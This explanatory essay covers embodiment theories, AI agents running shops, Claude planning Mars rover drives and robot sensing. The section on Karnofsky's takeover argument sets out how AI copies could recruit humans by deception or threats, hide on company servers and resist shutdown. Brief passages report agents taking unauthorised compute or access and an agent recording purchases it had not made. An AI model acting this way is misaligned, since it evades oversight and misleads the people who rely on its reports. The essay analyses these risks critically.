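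Brooks also argued from evolution that perception and movement are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Life took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. Language models, however, learned to write essays and prove theorems without any ability to move, while robots still struggle with things small children do easily. So Brooks was right that moving and perceiving are hard, but wrong if he thought machines had to master them first.

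His slogan works best when the sensors can reach the relevant part of the world. Herbert did not need a description of a can that was in front of it. Planning for next winter, or deciding whether an unbuilt bridge would stand, requires a model of something sensors can't detect.

Enactive theories of mind also make action central, but they are about what thinking and perceiving consist of. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). A later version by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë holds that perceiving is knowing how one's sensations would change as one moved. For example, people feel a sponge's softness in the way it gives as they press it, not in any single sensation in their fingers. If all perception works this way, a system that only receives images is missing part of seeing.

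The theory explains how we understand sponges more convincingly than how we understand prime numbers. Its defenders also have to distinguish between needing a body to learn something and using the body every time one thinks about it. People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, can still think, and some have dictated books by moving an eyelid. An enactivist can reply that they learned their concepts while they could move, and that their living bodies still affect their brains at every moment. The first point makes movement necessary for learning concepts but not for thinking with them, and the kittens that learned to judge depth without walking suggest that learning need not always involve the same movements. The second point changes the requirement from moving a body to being alive.

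### Minds that have to stay alive

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define life by its organisation. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes continually make both the components that carry them out and the boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic because its chemistry builds its membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the chemistry would stop. A car factory isn't, because it makes cars and depends on other factories for its machines.

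Maturana and Varela held that living is a process of cognition. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is food because the bacterium needs it to survive. Nothing is good or bad for a chatbot in this way, since its existence does not depend on its answers. The neurologist Antonio Damasio also links reasoning to life, arguing that emotions help people make decisions and that emotions grow out of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, chemistry and so on within safe limits.

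Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment. In their view, a digital agent with an equally demanding goal could develop the same intelligence, even though every intelligent being so far has been alive. A defender of the life-based view can object that a programmer chose the agent's goal, while an organism has its goal because of the kind of thing it is. It isn't obvious why this difference should matter for intelligence, since a program can plan a route to a destination that somebody else picked. The objection is stronger if the question is whether anything matters to the program.

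The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, though he accepts that machines could be intelligent without being conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because they do in humans. He also doubts that running the right program would be enough for consciousness. Software can move unchanged from one computer to another, but what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. On Seth's theory, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from the heart and other organs, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. He thinks that emotion and the basic feeling of being a self arise from this regulation, which extends down to the chemistry of individual cells. A computer could simulate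 the whole process, but that wouldn't necessarily make it conscious, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth presents this as a plausible position, not as proof that conscious AI is impossible.

Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever the parts are made of. They can accept that a simulated storm is not wet but reply that a simulated calculation really is a calculation, so the storm comparison works only if consciousness is more like a storm than a calculation. Chalmers developed a separate argument for their view in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, because every signal stays the same. If consciousness faded as the chips accumulated, the person would at some stage sincerely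 describe a vivid red while experiencing only a faint tinge. It seems unlikely that an otherwise clear-thinking person could be so wrong about their own experience, so Chalmers concludes that consciousness would survive the replacement.

Seth doubts that such chips are possible, because a neuron's signalling is closely tied to its metabolism. A chip that reproduced everything relevant might have to do much of what a living cell does. If so, we can't use the thought experiment to draw conclusions about ordinary computers. A functionalist can answer that any effect of metabolism on the rest of the brain is one more input or output for the chip to copy. No experiment has yet settled the question, because researchers have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine that talks like a person.

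### Would a robot that manages its own energy qualify?

A robot that monitors its battery and drives to a charger when the charge runs low has senses, acts, and does some things to keep itself running. Brooks would find little missing. Harnad would want it to learn to recognise and talk about chargers and a great many other things as well as a person does.

The robot falls well short of Maturana and Varela's definition of a living system, because it regulates one quantity but makes none of its own parts. It depends mostly on a factory and a repair shop to keep it in existence. It also has much less at stake than an animal, whose body has to keep working to remain intact. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone plugs it in, but feeding an animal that has starved to death will not revive it.

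In 2019 Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed robots that would regulate their own bodies, as animals do. The robots would have soft bodies that could be damaged, sensors throughout them, and a controller whose main goal was to keep the body within safe limits. Man and Damasio hoped that such machines might come to have something like feelings. A functionalist could agree, if the regulation was organised in the right way. Seth's argument suggests that this regulation would not be enough, because the robot's chips would still run without having to maintain their own structure.

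A system of machines that mined its own materials and built its own replacements would come closer to Maturana and Varela's definition of life than any single robot could. Whether it counted as alive would depend partly on whether it also produced a boundary around itself, as a cell does, though it could keep itself running without one.

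## What can an AI without a body bring about in the physical world?

An AI system in a data centre can change physical things by asking or paying people to act, by buying goods and services, or by sending commands to machines that belong to others. For example, it can email someone and ask them to lift a box. Each method requires something that somebody else has to provide first.

| Route | What the AI needs first | Where it usually fails |
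|---|---|---|
| Asking or paying people | A way to contact them, money, and someone who can legally employ them | It forgets what it agreed, gives in to requests, and can't easily check the work |
| Buying goods and services | A payment card or account, and often a person's approval | It orders the wrong things or misjudges prices |
| Operating others' machines | Permission, and a machine that accepts commands from software | Many machines have no such connection, and the AI may know little about their surroundings |

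The second route can work with very little supervision once someone has authorised the payment. e-biznes.pl's *Co rok zakupów z AI zmienił dla polskiego sklepu?* describes a Polish pilot from September 2026 that consisted of one purchase. A customer asked an AI agent to buy a particular cream when it came back into stock and approved the order in a banking app. When the cream reappeared, the agent put it in the basket and paid. Running a business takes thousands of such decisions, and the best evidence on whether an AI can make them comes from a series of shops.

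### The office fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up the shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius had a starting balance, web search, a place to keep notes, a channel for talking to customers, and control of the checkout prices. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon's staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

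Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at business, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others followed, so Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they made up nearly all its customers. When one questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

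Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and browse suppliers' websites. One of the most effective changes was making it research prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Even so, by the end the business rarely had a loss-making week, and it had machines in New York and London as well as two in San Francisco.

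Claudius still couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when it got into trouble. It was ready to fix a price for onions months in advance, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee intervened. It also tried to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters who ran a machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock.

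In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, couldn't run a profitable vending machine. That is probably no longer true for a machine in a friendly office. Anthropic's December results, from a smaller model, already came close to contradicting it. In June, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better at the vending business (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But he gave no profit figures, and whether the machine is profitable depends on whether the costs include the AI's computing and the wages of the people who fill the machine.

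Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering test, in which Andon asked an agent to buy supplies for a Fortune conference while about 25 journalists bombarded it with requests. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the supplies arrived in time.

### A shop with a lease and staff

Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock and haggled with suppliers. It also bought the shop's internet service, rubbish collection and security system, according to an NBC News article quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a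 Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

An AI with a card and a phone line can turn an empty room into a working shop, but Luna has not made its shop profitable. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 of the budget remained, revenue was about $20,000, and the AI bill from Anthropic was also about $20,000. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported Luna "down $62,000" a month earlier, possibly because someone mistook the remaining balance for the loss.) Revenue averaged roughly $130 a day, while Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500.

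The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 drop in the budget. If the revenue went into the same account, Luna has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000, which leaves $2,500 for stock and several people's wages. That is far too little, so Andon Labs must be paying some costs separately.

Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary bad judgement. It ordered too many scented candles and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Other mistakes seem to come more from knowing a place only through photographs and messages. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that an agent called Mona, at Andon's café in Stockholm, ordered 120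 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon eventually prompted Luna to search its records and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out. The company has also stepped in several times over labour law. Employees unlock the shop, stock the shelves and watch for shoplifters. One of them told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

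It's hard to say how much of the loss is the AI's fault. A human manager might also struggle to sell candles and board games at that rent, and there is no comparable shop run by a human. Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in Andon's tests. If so, part of the problem is that developers train models to be agreeable, and they could change that training more easily than they could fix a lack of ability.

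### Hiring a painter

The AI Luna interviewed about 20 people by video call, with its camera off, and chose the shop's staff. But Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their jobs don't depend on the AI alone. The shop's painters are a better example of an AI hiring people. Luna found them on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* gives this account, based on reporting by Bloomberg and information from Andon.

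A finished paint job is better evidence that an AI agent can get physical work done than any number of people signing up to work for agents, because a sign-up doesn't show that an agent can describe a task, judge the result and pay for it. The same caution applies to Pion, a platform Andon announced in September 2026, because it is so far a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run other people's companies.

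The example of the painters also shows that an AI needs little special infrastructure to reach people. Yelp did not have to change anything, and the painters could treat Luna like any other customer. Luna needed money that cleared, a phone number, and premises that Andon Labs had leased.

### Planning a drive on Mars

An AI that operates a machine directly doesn't need a worker such as a painter, but somebody has to connect it to the machine. Petersson jokes that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no standard way for software to send it commands. The GPT-5 protein experiments worked because Ginkgo had already built a laboratory that software could run. Better robots would let AIs do many more tasks this way.

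The most distant example so far is on Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in January 2026 that Claude had planned two drives for the Perseverance rover the month before. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover in real time. Human planners normally study pictures of the ground and choose a series of waypoints, and the rover finds its own way from each one to the next. For these drives, Claude used images taken from orbit to choose the waypoints and wrote them in the rover's command language.

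Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, and made small changes where the photographs showed the sand more clearly. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Claude therefore affected where a one-tonne machine went on another planet, although it had no sensors or motors of its own there. The corrections were small, which suggests that most of its plan was usable. But the drives did not test what Claude could do unsupervised, because people chose the goal, supplied the images, checked the plan and sent the commands.

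### Could an AI pay its own electricity bill?

An AI that can earn money can obtain energy without its own power station by renting a computer in a data centre. The rent pays for the electricity, the cooling and the replacement of broken parts. To do this, the AI needs a paying customer, an account that can hold the money, and a cloud company willing to rent to it or to someone acting for it.

The cost is easy to estimate for one accelerator, meaning a GPU or a similar chip. Rental prices vary between companies and change often, so assume a round $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used model. A month has about 730 hours:

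$3 × 730 = $2,190 a month

Each extra dollar on the hourly price adds $730 to the monthly rent. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $100, or roughly 5% of the rent. Most of the rent pays for the chip, the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

A leading model needs more than one accelerator. Even at half a byte each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's model take up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least ten, which together cost about $22,000 a month. But ten accelerators can serve many users at once, so an agent that shares them pays much less. Luna's AI bill was about $4,000 a month.

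Luna's revenue was also about $4,000 a month, which could have covered the AI bill, including electricity, if the shop had had no other costs. A business with no rent, stock or staff, such as writing software, would have a better chance. Anthropic noted in its first report on Claudius that more autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, and researchers have occasionally found agents taking computing power or access that nobody had given them. Taking resources in this way is still far from earning an income and using it to keep running, which no AI did in the shop trials.

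Luna could not simply move to a rented computer either, because an AI needs a copy of its parameters to run on hardware it chooses. Luna uses Claude through Anthropic, which keeps the model's parameters private and could stop serving Luna at any time. Models whose developers publish the parameters, as DeepSeek does, don't face this obstacle.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

These trials involve single agents with small budgets. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022, Holden Karnofsky considers what a very large number of more capable AIs could do. He leaves aside whether they would want to harm people and asks whether they could succeed if they did. His argument runs as follows:

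1. Suppose developers build an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. It has no body and is no cleverer than a capable human.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to buy or rent more hardware, which would run more copies.
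4. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
5. If a population of that size worked together against humanity, it could win.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge, fast-growing group of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry if such people wanted to bring down civilisation, even though they could not touch anything here.

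An appendix to the Cold Takes essay suggests how the AIs might stop people from switching off their servers. They could use money, promises, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers in their own names. Or they could stay on a company's computers while appearing to do useful work there. They could then make more money, design weapons and arrange for factories to build robots. Karnofsky calls the details speculative and does not rely on any one of them.

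The obvious objection is that nearly every step needs people to keep cooperating. Someone has to make the chips, supply the electricity, accept the payments and do whatever the AIs can't do through a computer. If enough people refused to work for the AIs, their money would buy nothing. Karnofsky's AIs would depend on the civilisation they were attacking, unlike a group on another planet, which would have its own farms and power stations.

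But people can cooperate without intending to help an AI take power. Luna's painters needed no motive beyond their pay, and a landlord or cloud company may never learn who is behind an order. Even if most people refused to help, that would not stop the AIs if enough others kept selling them what they needed. The objection therefore works only if people recognise the danger and coordinate their response. Both are easier when the AIs need whole industries than when they need one warehouse full of servers.

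The objection is much stronger against an AI that tries to do without people altogether. Karnofsky's AIs could gain a great deal of power while people still did their physical work, but they could not safely destroy or alienate those people until machines could replace them. His first premise also assumes AIs far more capable than Luna, which forgets its own attendance policy and can't yet do everything a remote shop manager does. Running more copies of Luna would not produce the workforce he describes.

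## How well can robots sense and handle the world?

An AI agent such as Luna hires people for physical work because it has no hands. Robots could do that work if they could handle ordinary objects reliably. But even picking up a cup takes several sensors and programs, and a fault in any of them can make the robot drop the cup.

### From a camera image to a motor

Suppose a robot arm stands at a kitchen counter and someone types "put the cup on the shelf". Many robots split such a job between two models, which Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, call the orchestrator and the executor. The orchestrator is a language model that plans and talks to people. The executor is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It picks up the cup in a loop:

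1. Cameras photograph the counter, and sensors in the arm report the angle of each joint. Some robots also measure the force on the gripper.
2. Software converts the images, readings and instruction into lists of numbers, much as a chatbot does with a photograph.
3. The VLA calculates the next movement. For an arm this is often seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for opening or closing the gripper.
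4. A conventional program works out which joint angles would put the hand there, and controllers adjust the current in the motors until the joints reach those angles.
5. The cameras photograph the result, and the loop starts again.

Developers usually build a VLA from a model that already connects images with text, so it can recognise a cup before it has controlled a robot. One common method divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 steps and treats each step as a token, so the model predicts movements the way a chatbot predicts words. If the hand can move up to five centimetres either way in one cycle, each step is about 0.4 millimetres.

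The model learns which movements to predict from recordings of movements, and the web contains very few that a robot can copy directly. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, describes two main sources. One is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, for example by moving a second copy of it or wearing a headset, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The other is video of people using their own hands, which the companies Figure and Tesla have chosen for their humanoid robots. Developers also use simulations, which make practice easy to repeat but only approximate the physics of two objects touching.

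### Familiar tasks and new ones

A robot's success rate depends heavily on how closely a task resembles its training. At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this in *Claude plays robotics* (2026), using a simulated arm and 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They first had general language models steer the arm without a vision-language-action model (VLA). After each movement, the model received new images and force readings from the gripper, and replied with seven numbers. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and several others completed none.

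The researchers then added a VLA called MolmoAct, whose suggestions the language model could accept, edit or replace. Every language model did far better with this help, but MolmoAct did even better on its own. Mythos Preview lost more than some older models did because it overruled good suggestions too often.

The result reversed on three extra tasks, which were set in the same simulated scenes as some of the original 40 but were not part of the benchmark. MolmoAct failed at all three. Several language models had some success by correcting it, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Three tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but MolmoAct's failure shows that a VLA can do well on a standard benchmark and still be unable to apply the same skills to a new goal, even when the room and objects stay the same.

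Small failure rates also matter more the longer a robot works alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of successes before the first failure is

p / (1 − p)

A robot that handles one object a minute with 95% reliability would fail, and need someone's help, about once every 20 minutes. At 99.9% reliability, it would fail about once every 17 hours of work. The 95% reliable robot could therefore look impressive in a short demonstration and still need frequent help in a kitchen.

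### What the fingers add

A camera can show where a cup is but often not how hard to grip it. A gripper with two flat fingers holds a cup by friction, so each finger must press with a force F of at least

F = mg / 2μ

Here m is the mass of the cup, g is the strength of gravity, and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. With μ = 0.5, a full paper cup of 300 grams needs about 3 newtons from each finger, and an empty one of 10 grams needs about 0.1, though the two may look the same from the side. If the cup is wet and μ falls by half, the fingers must press twice as hard to keep it from slipping, but too much force crushes it.

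People estimate how hard to grip an object from what they see, then adjust by touch. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect how far the skin has stretched. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also detect force.

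Robot hands vary widely:

| Hand or sensor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Human hand | About 17,000 receptors for light pressure, plus stretch, temperature and pain |
| Simple two-finger gripper | Often no touch at all, though the motor's current gives a rough idea of the force |
| Force sensor in a robot's wrist | Six numbers, for push and twist in three directions |
| BioTac artificial fingertip | 19 electrodes, plus pressure, vibration and temperature |
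| Camera behind a soft gel, as in GelSight | An image of how an object dents the gel, often with hundreds of thousands of pixels |

The camera and gel sensor has far more sensing points than a human fingertip, but it doesn't measure everything a fingertip does. To follow a vibration of 200 cycles a second, a sensor must take more than 400 readings a second, while an ordinary camera takes 30 or 60 pictures a second. A sensor that covers one fingertip also doesn't measure contact on the palm or the sides of the fingers. A more important question is whether a robot needs all of this information.

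### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks says that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from their current training, however much money investors spend on it. His argument has four steps:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept what people need. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs in order to understand speech.
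3. Nobody has comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.
4. Companies are training humanoids on video, or on teleoperation with little or no information about force, so the data leaves out much of what the robots need to learn.

His most vivid evidence for step 1 is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Her brain, eyes and muscles are the same in both films, so the difference must come from touch. She still lights the match, however, and she had learned to use matches with working fingertips. The films therefore show that touch makes the task much easier, but not that the task requires it.

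Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed everyday tests for humanoids that illustrate the same difficulty. In the version published by IEEE Spectrum, a robot has to spray window cleaner, which takes one strong finger that moves independently. It also has to pick up a knife, then shift its grip until it can scoop and spread peanut butter. In the hardest test of tool use, the robot receives a ring with at least two keys and has to use one. By contrast, Holson notes that a robot can fold towels by opening and closing its grippers, and that errors of one to three centimetres do no harm. A video of a robot folding laundry is therefore poor evidence that it could use a key.

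#### How well can other senses replace touch?

Robots don't have to copy human senses. Driverless cars commonly carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light, something no human driver can do. A camera in a robot's palm can show a cup starting to slip, and the current in a motor can indicate grip force because it rises as the fingers press harder. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics put a camera in one of its grippers to guide it towards objects.

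Surgeons have operated with the da Vinci robotic system for about two decades, though most versions give them little or no feeling of force. They judge the tension in a thread from a magnified image, and they can tie knots well enough to close wounds. Vision can evidently replace a good deal of touch if the controller is skilled enough. But the instruments are expensive and specialised, and every surgeon learned what thread and flesh feel like long before using them.

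The data-processing inequality limits what a robot can learn from film in place of touch, as it limits what can be learned from any sensor. If films of a full cup and an empty cup look identical, no amount of training on them will reveal the difference in grip. Film carries some information about force whenever something bends, tilts or slips. A robot can also solve the cup problem by lifting gently, checking whether the cup moves, and squeezing a little harder if necessary. Step 4 is therefore strongest for tasks in which the important contact is hidden and mistakes matter, such as fitting a key into a lock.

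Researchers are working on step 3. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wearing it moves their fingers to control a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand's touch sensors record each contact, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. If equipment like this became cheap, companies could collect the missing data. Brooks expects that to take a long time and thinks even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use. That forecast is less certain than his argument about the data, because it also depends on how fast the new equipment improves. He also has a commercial interest, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it doesn't make humanoids.

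People can also change the job to suit the robot. Warehouses use suction cups to lift parcels, and Brooks says soft packaging and suction cups have developed together, making packages easier to grab. A factory run by machines could go further and use parts designed for simple grippers. The lack of touch is a much greater obstacle for a robot that has to work in any human home, as the makers of humanoids promise theirs will.

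### What a missing sensor costs a car

Cars have tested the idea of sensor substitution on public roads. Most driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar together. A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times its return. If the pulse takes t seconds and light travels at speed c, the distance is

d = ct / 2

If a lidar's laser pulse returns after 400 billionths of a second, the object it hit is 60 metres away. Radar measures distance the same way with radio waves, and can also measure how fast the object is approaching. It gives a much coarser picture than a camera and can't read a sign, but its waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light and the lidar's laser. Low sun, which can dazzle a camera, has little effect on radar.

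Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone and began dropping radar in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software (FSD) steers and brakes the car while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 18, 2026) presents the agency's findings so far. It lists nine crashes, one fatal, and raises the concern that FSD fails to detect when glare or airborne matter such as dust has badly degraded its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. In its answers to the agency, Tesla also reported further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected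 it. Tesla thinks a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

NHTSA has upgraded its Tesla case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On July 2, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla how far its driving system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has not concluded that the cars need radar, and it has not ordered a recall.

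To estimate how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented, we would need to compare these cars with similar ones that had radar and drove in similar conditions. There is still good reason to expect radar to help. Suppose that in bad glare a camera misses a stopped car one time in ten, and a radar also misses it one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss it only one time in a hundred. A second camera facing the same sun would help much less, because the glare affects both cameras.

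Some of the problem may lie in software. Tesla has said that it can now work from the camera's raw count of light particles, and that this eliminates the degradation from glare. This is plausible if ordinary image processing discards detail that the raw count still contains, but it can't restore detail that never reached the sensor, for instance because dust blocked the light. The defect NHTSA is investigating is that the system fails to recognise when its cameras have become unreliable, whereas a dazzled human driver knows they can't see well and can slow down.

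### Putting a language model in charge

Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop, built Butter-Bench to test the orchestrator alone. Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar but no arms, so it needed no VLA. A language model could tell it to drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map it had made, or send messages. The goal was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Six models each tried every task five times. Three people did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page, without seeing the building first.

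| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

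Overall, people averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and a Google model trained specifically for robots scored 27%. Grok 4 announced one delivery and drove to its charger six seconds later. The researchers think Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning was lucky, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the corner.

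With only three people and five attempts per model, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the people's lead is too wide to be chance. They had the same camera, map and wheels as the models, so their lead did not come from better hardware. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) tried a similar arrangement with a simpler robot. GPT-5.1 received one low-resolution photograph at a time and could drive forwards or backwards for a chosen time or turn by a chosen angle. It had to find a toy penguin and touch it. In one run, the robot drove so far that the penguin disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 worked out that the toy must now be to the left and turned that way. Later in the run, it lost the penguin again, noticed a different penguin across the room, and drove to that instead.

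GPT-5.1 touched the toy penguin in four of five attempts. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't feel because it had no touch sensor. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it fully succeeded in two runs, failed in two, and in one found the penguin but couldn't topple it. After one collision, it backed away to look, saw that the penguin was still standing, and hit it again.

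Spinelli and Martins say this result challenges the view that such intelligence needs a body first. It does suggest that a model can learn something about movement and collisions from text and images. But OpenAI doesn't disclose everything GPT-5.1 learned from, so its training may have included material from robots. With only five attempts, a robot that succeeds four times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Spinelli and Martins didn't measure how people would do with the same robot. GPT-5.1 tended to approach the penguin in a spiral, while they note that a person would normally turn to face it before driving at it.

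Newer models are much better at programming robots than at steering them precisely. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 12 minutes to connect to a robot dog's camera and lidar, write a program to drive it, track its position and detect a beach ball. A team of Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics, helped by an older Claude, had needed 264 minutes in August 2025. But Opus 4.7 could not make the dog push the ball back to its starting point, because it hit the ball with too little control. People could do this with a handheld controller after some practice, although the employees' program for doing it automatically also failed.

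Berman and colleagues also tested language models outside the simulator, using them to control the same kind of robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin but misjudged it as safely to one side and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a lap of the office corridors. The models missed turnings or wrongly registered turns as made.

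### Sensors, bodies or software?

For getting around a building, most of the remaining gap seems to be in the software. The Butter-Bench comparison is direct evidence, and Berman and colleagues found more evidence by giving models extra help with the simulated arm. Adding a map of the distance to every point in the image made little difference. But when Mythos Preview could move a small cross over the image and use a tool to look up what was there and how far away it was, its success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The map already contained the distances that the tool reported one at a time, so the models had lacked a way to use that information.

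Another test also indicates that newer models make better use of the same camera. When Berman and colleagues replaced the images with another model's written descriptions, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse, evidently because the descriptions left out details that these newer models had been extracting from the pictures.

The language models were also too slow to control the legs directly. That would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its reply. A small, fast network trained for walking mostly removes this problem, because the language model then only has to choose a direction. Without such a network, no model ever got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

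A robot's body matters more for fine work. Brooks says most robot hands are still two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He also quotes Holson's point that a robot trained by teleoperation can only do as well as the person steering it. If an expert operator can't turn a key with a robot's fingers, better software trained on that operator's attempts is unlikely to learn how.

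Sensors are the main limit when a robot needs missing information immediately and can't get it any other way, as with a car ahead in thick dust or a key jammed inside a lock. Such cases are common enough to keep robots out of many jobs. But engineers already know how to fit radar to cars and are learning how to add touch sensors to robot hands, so these cases don't show that AI is stuck with poor senses.

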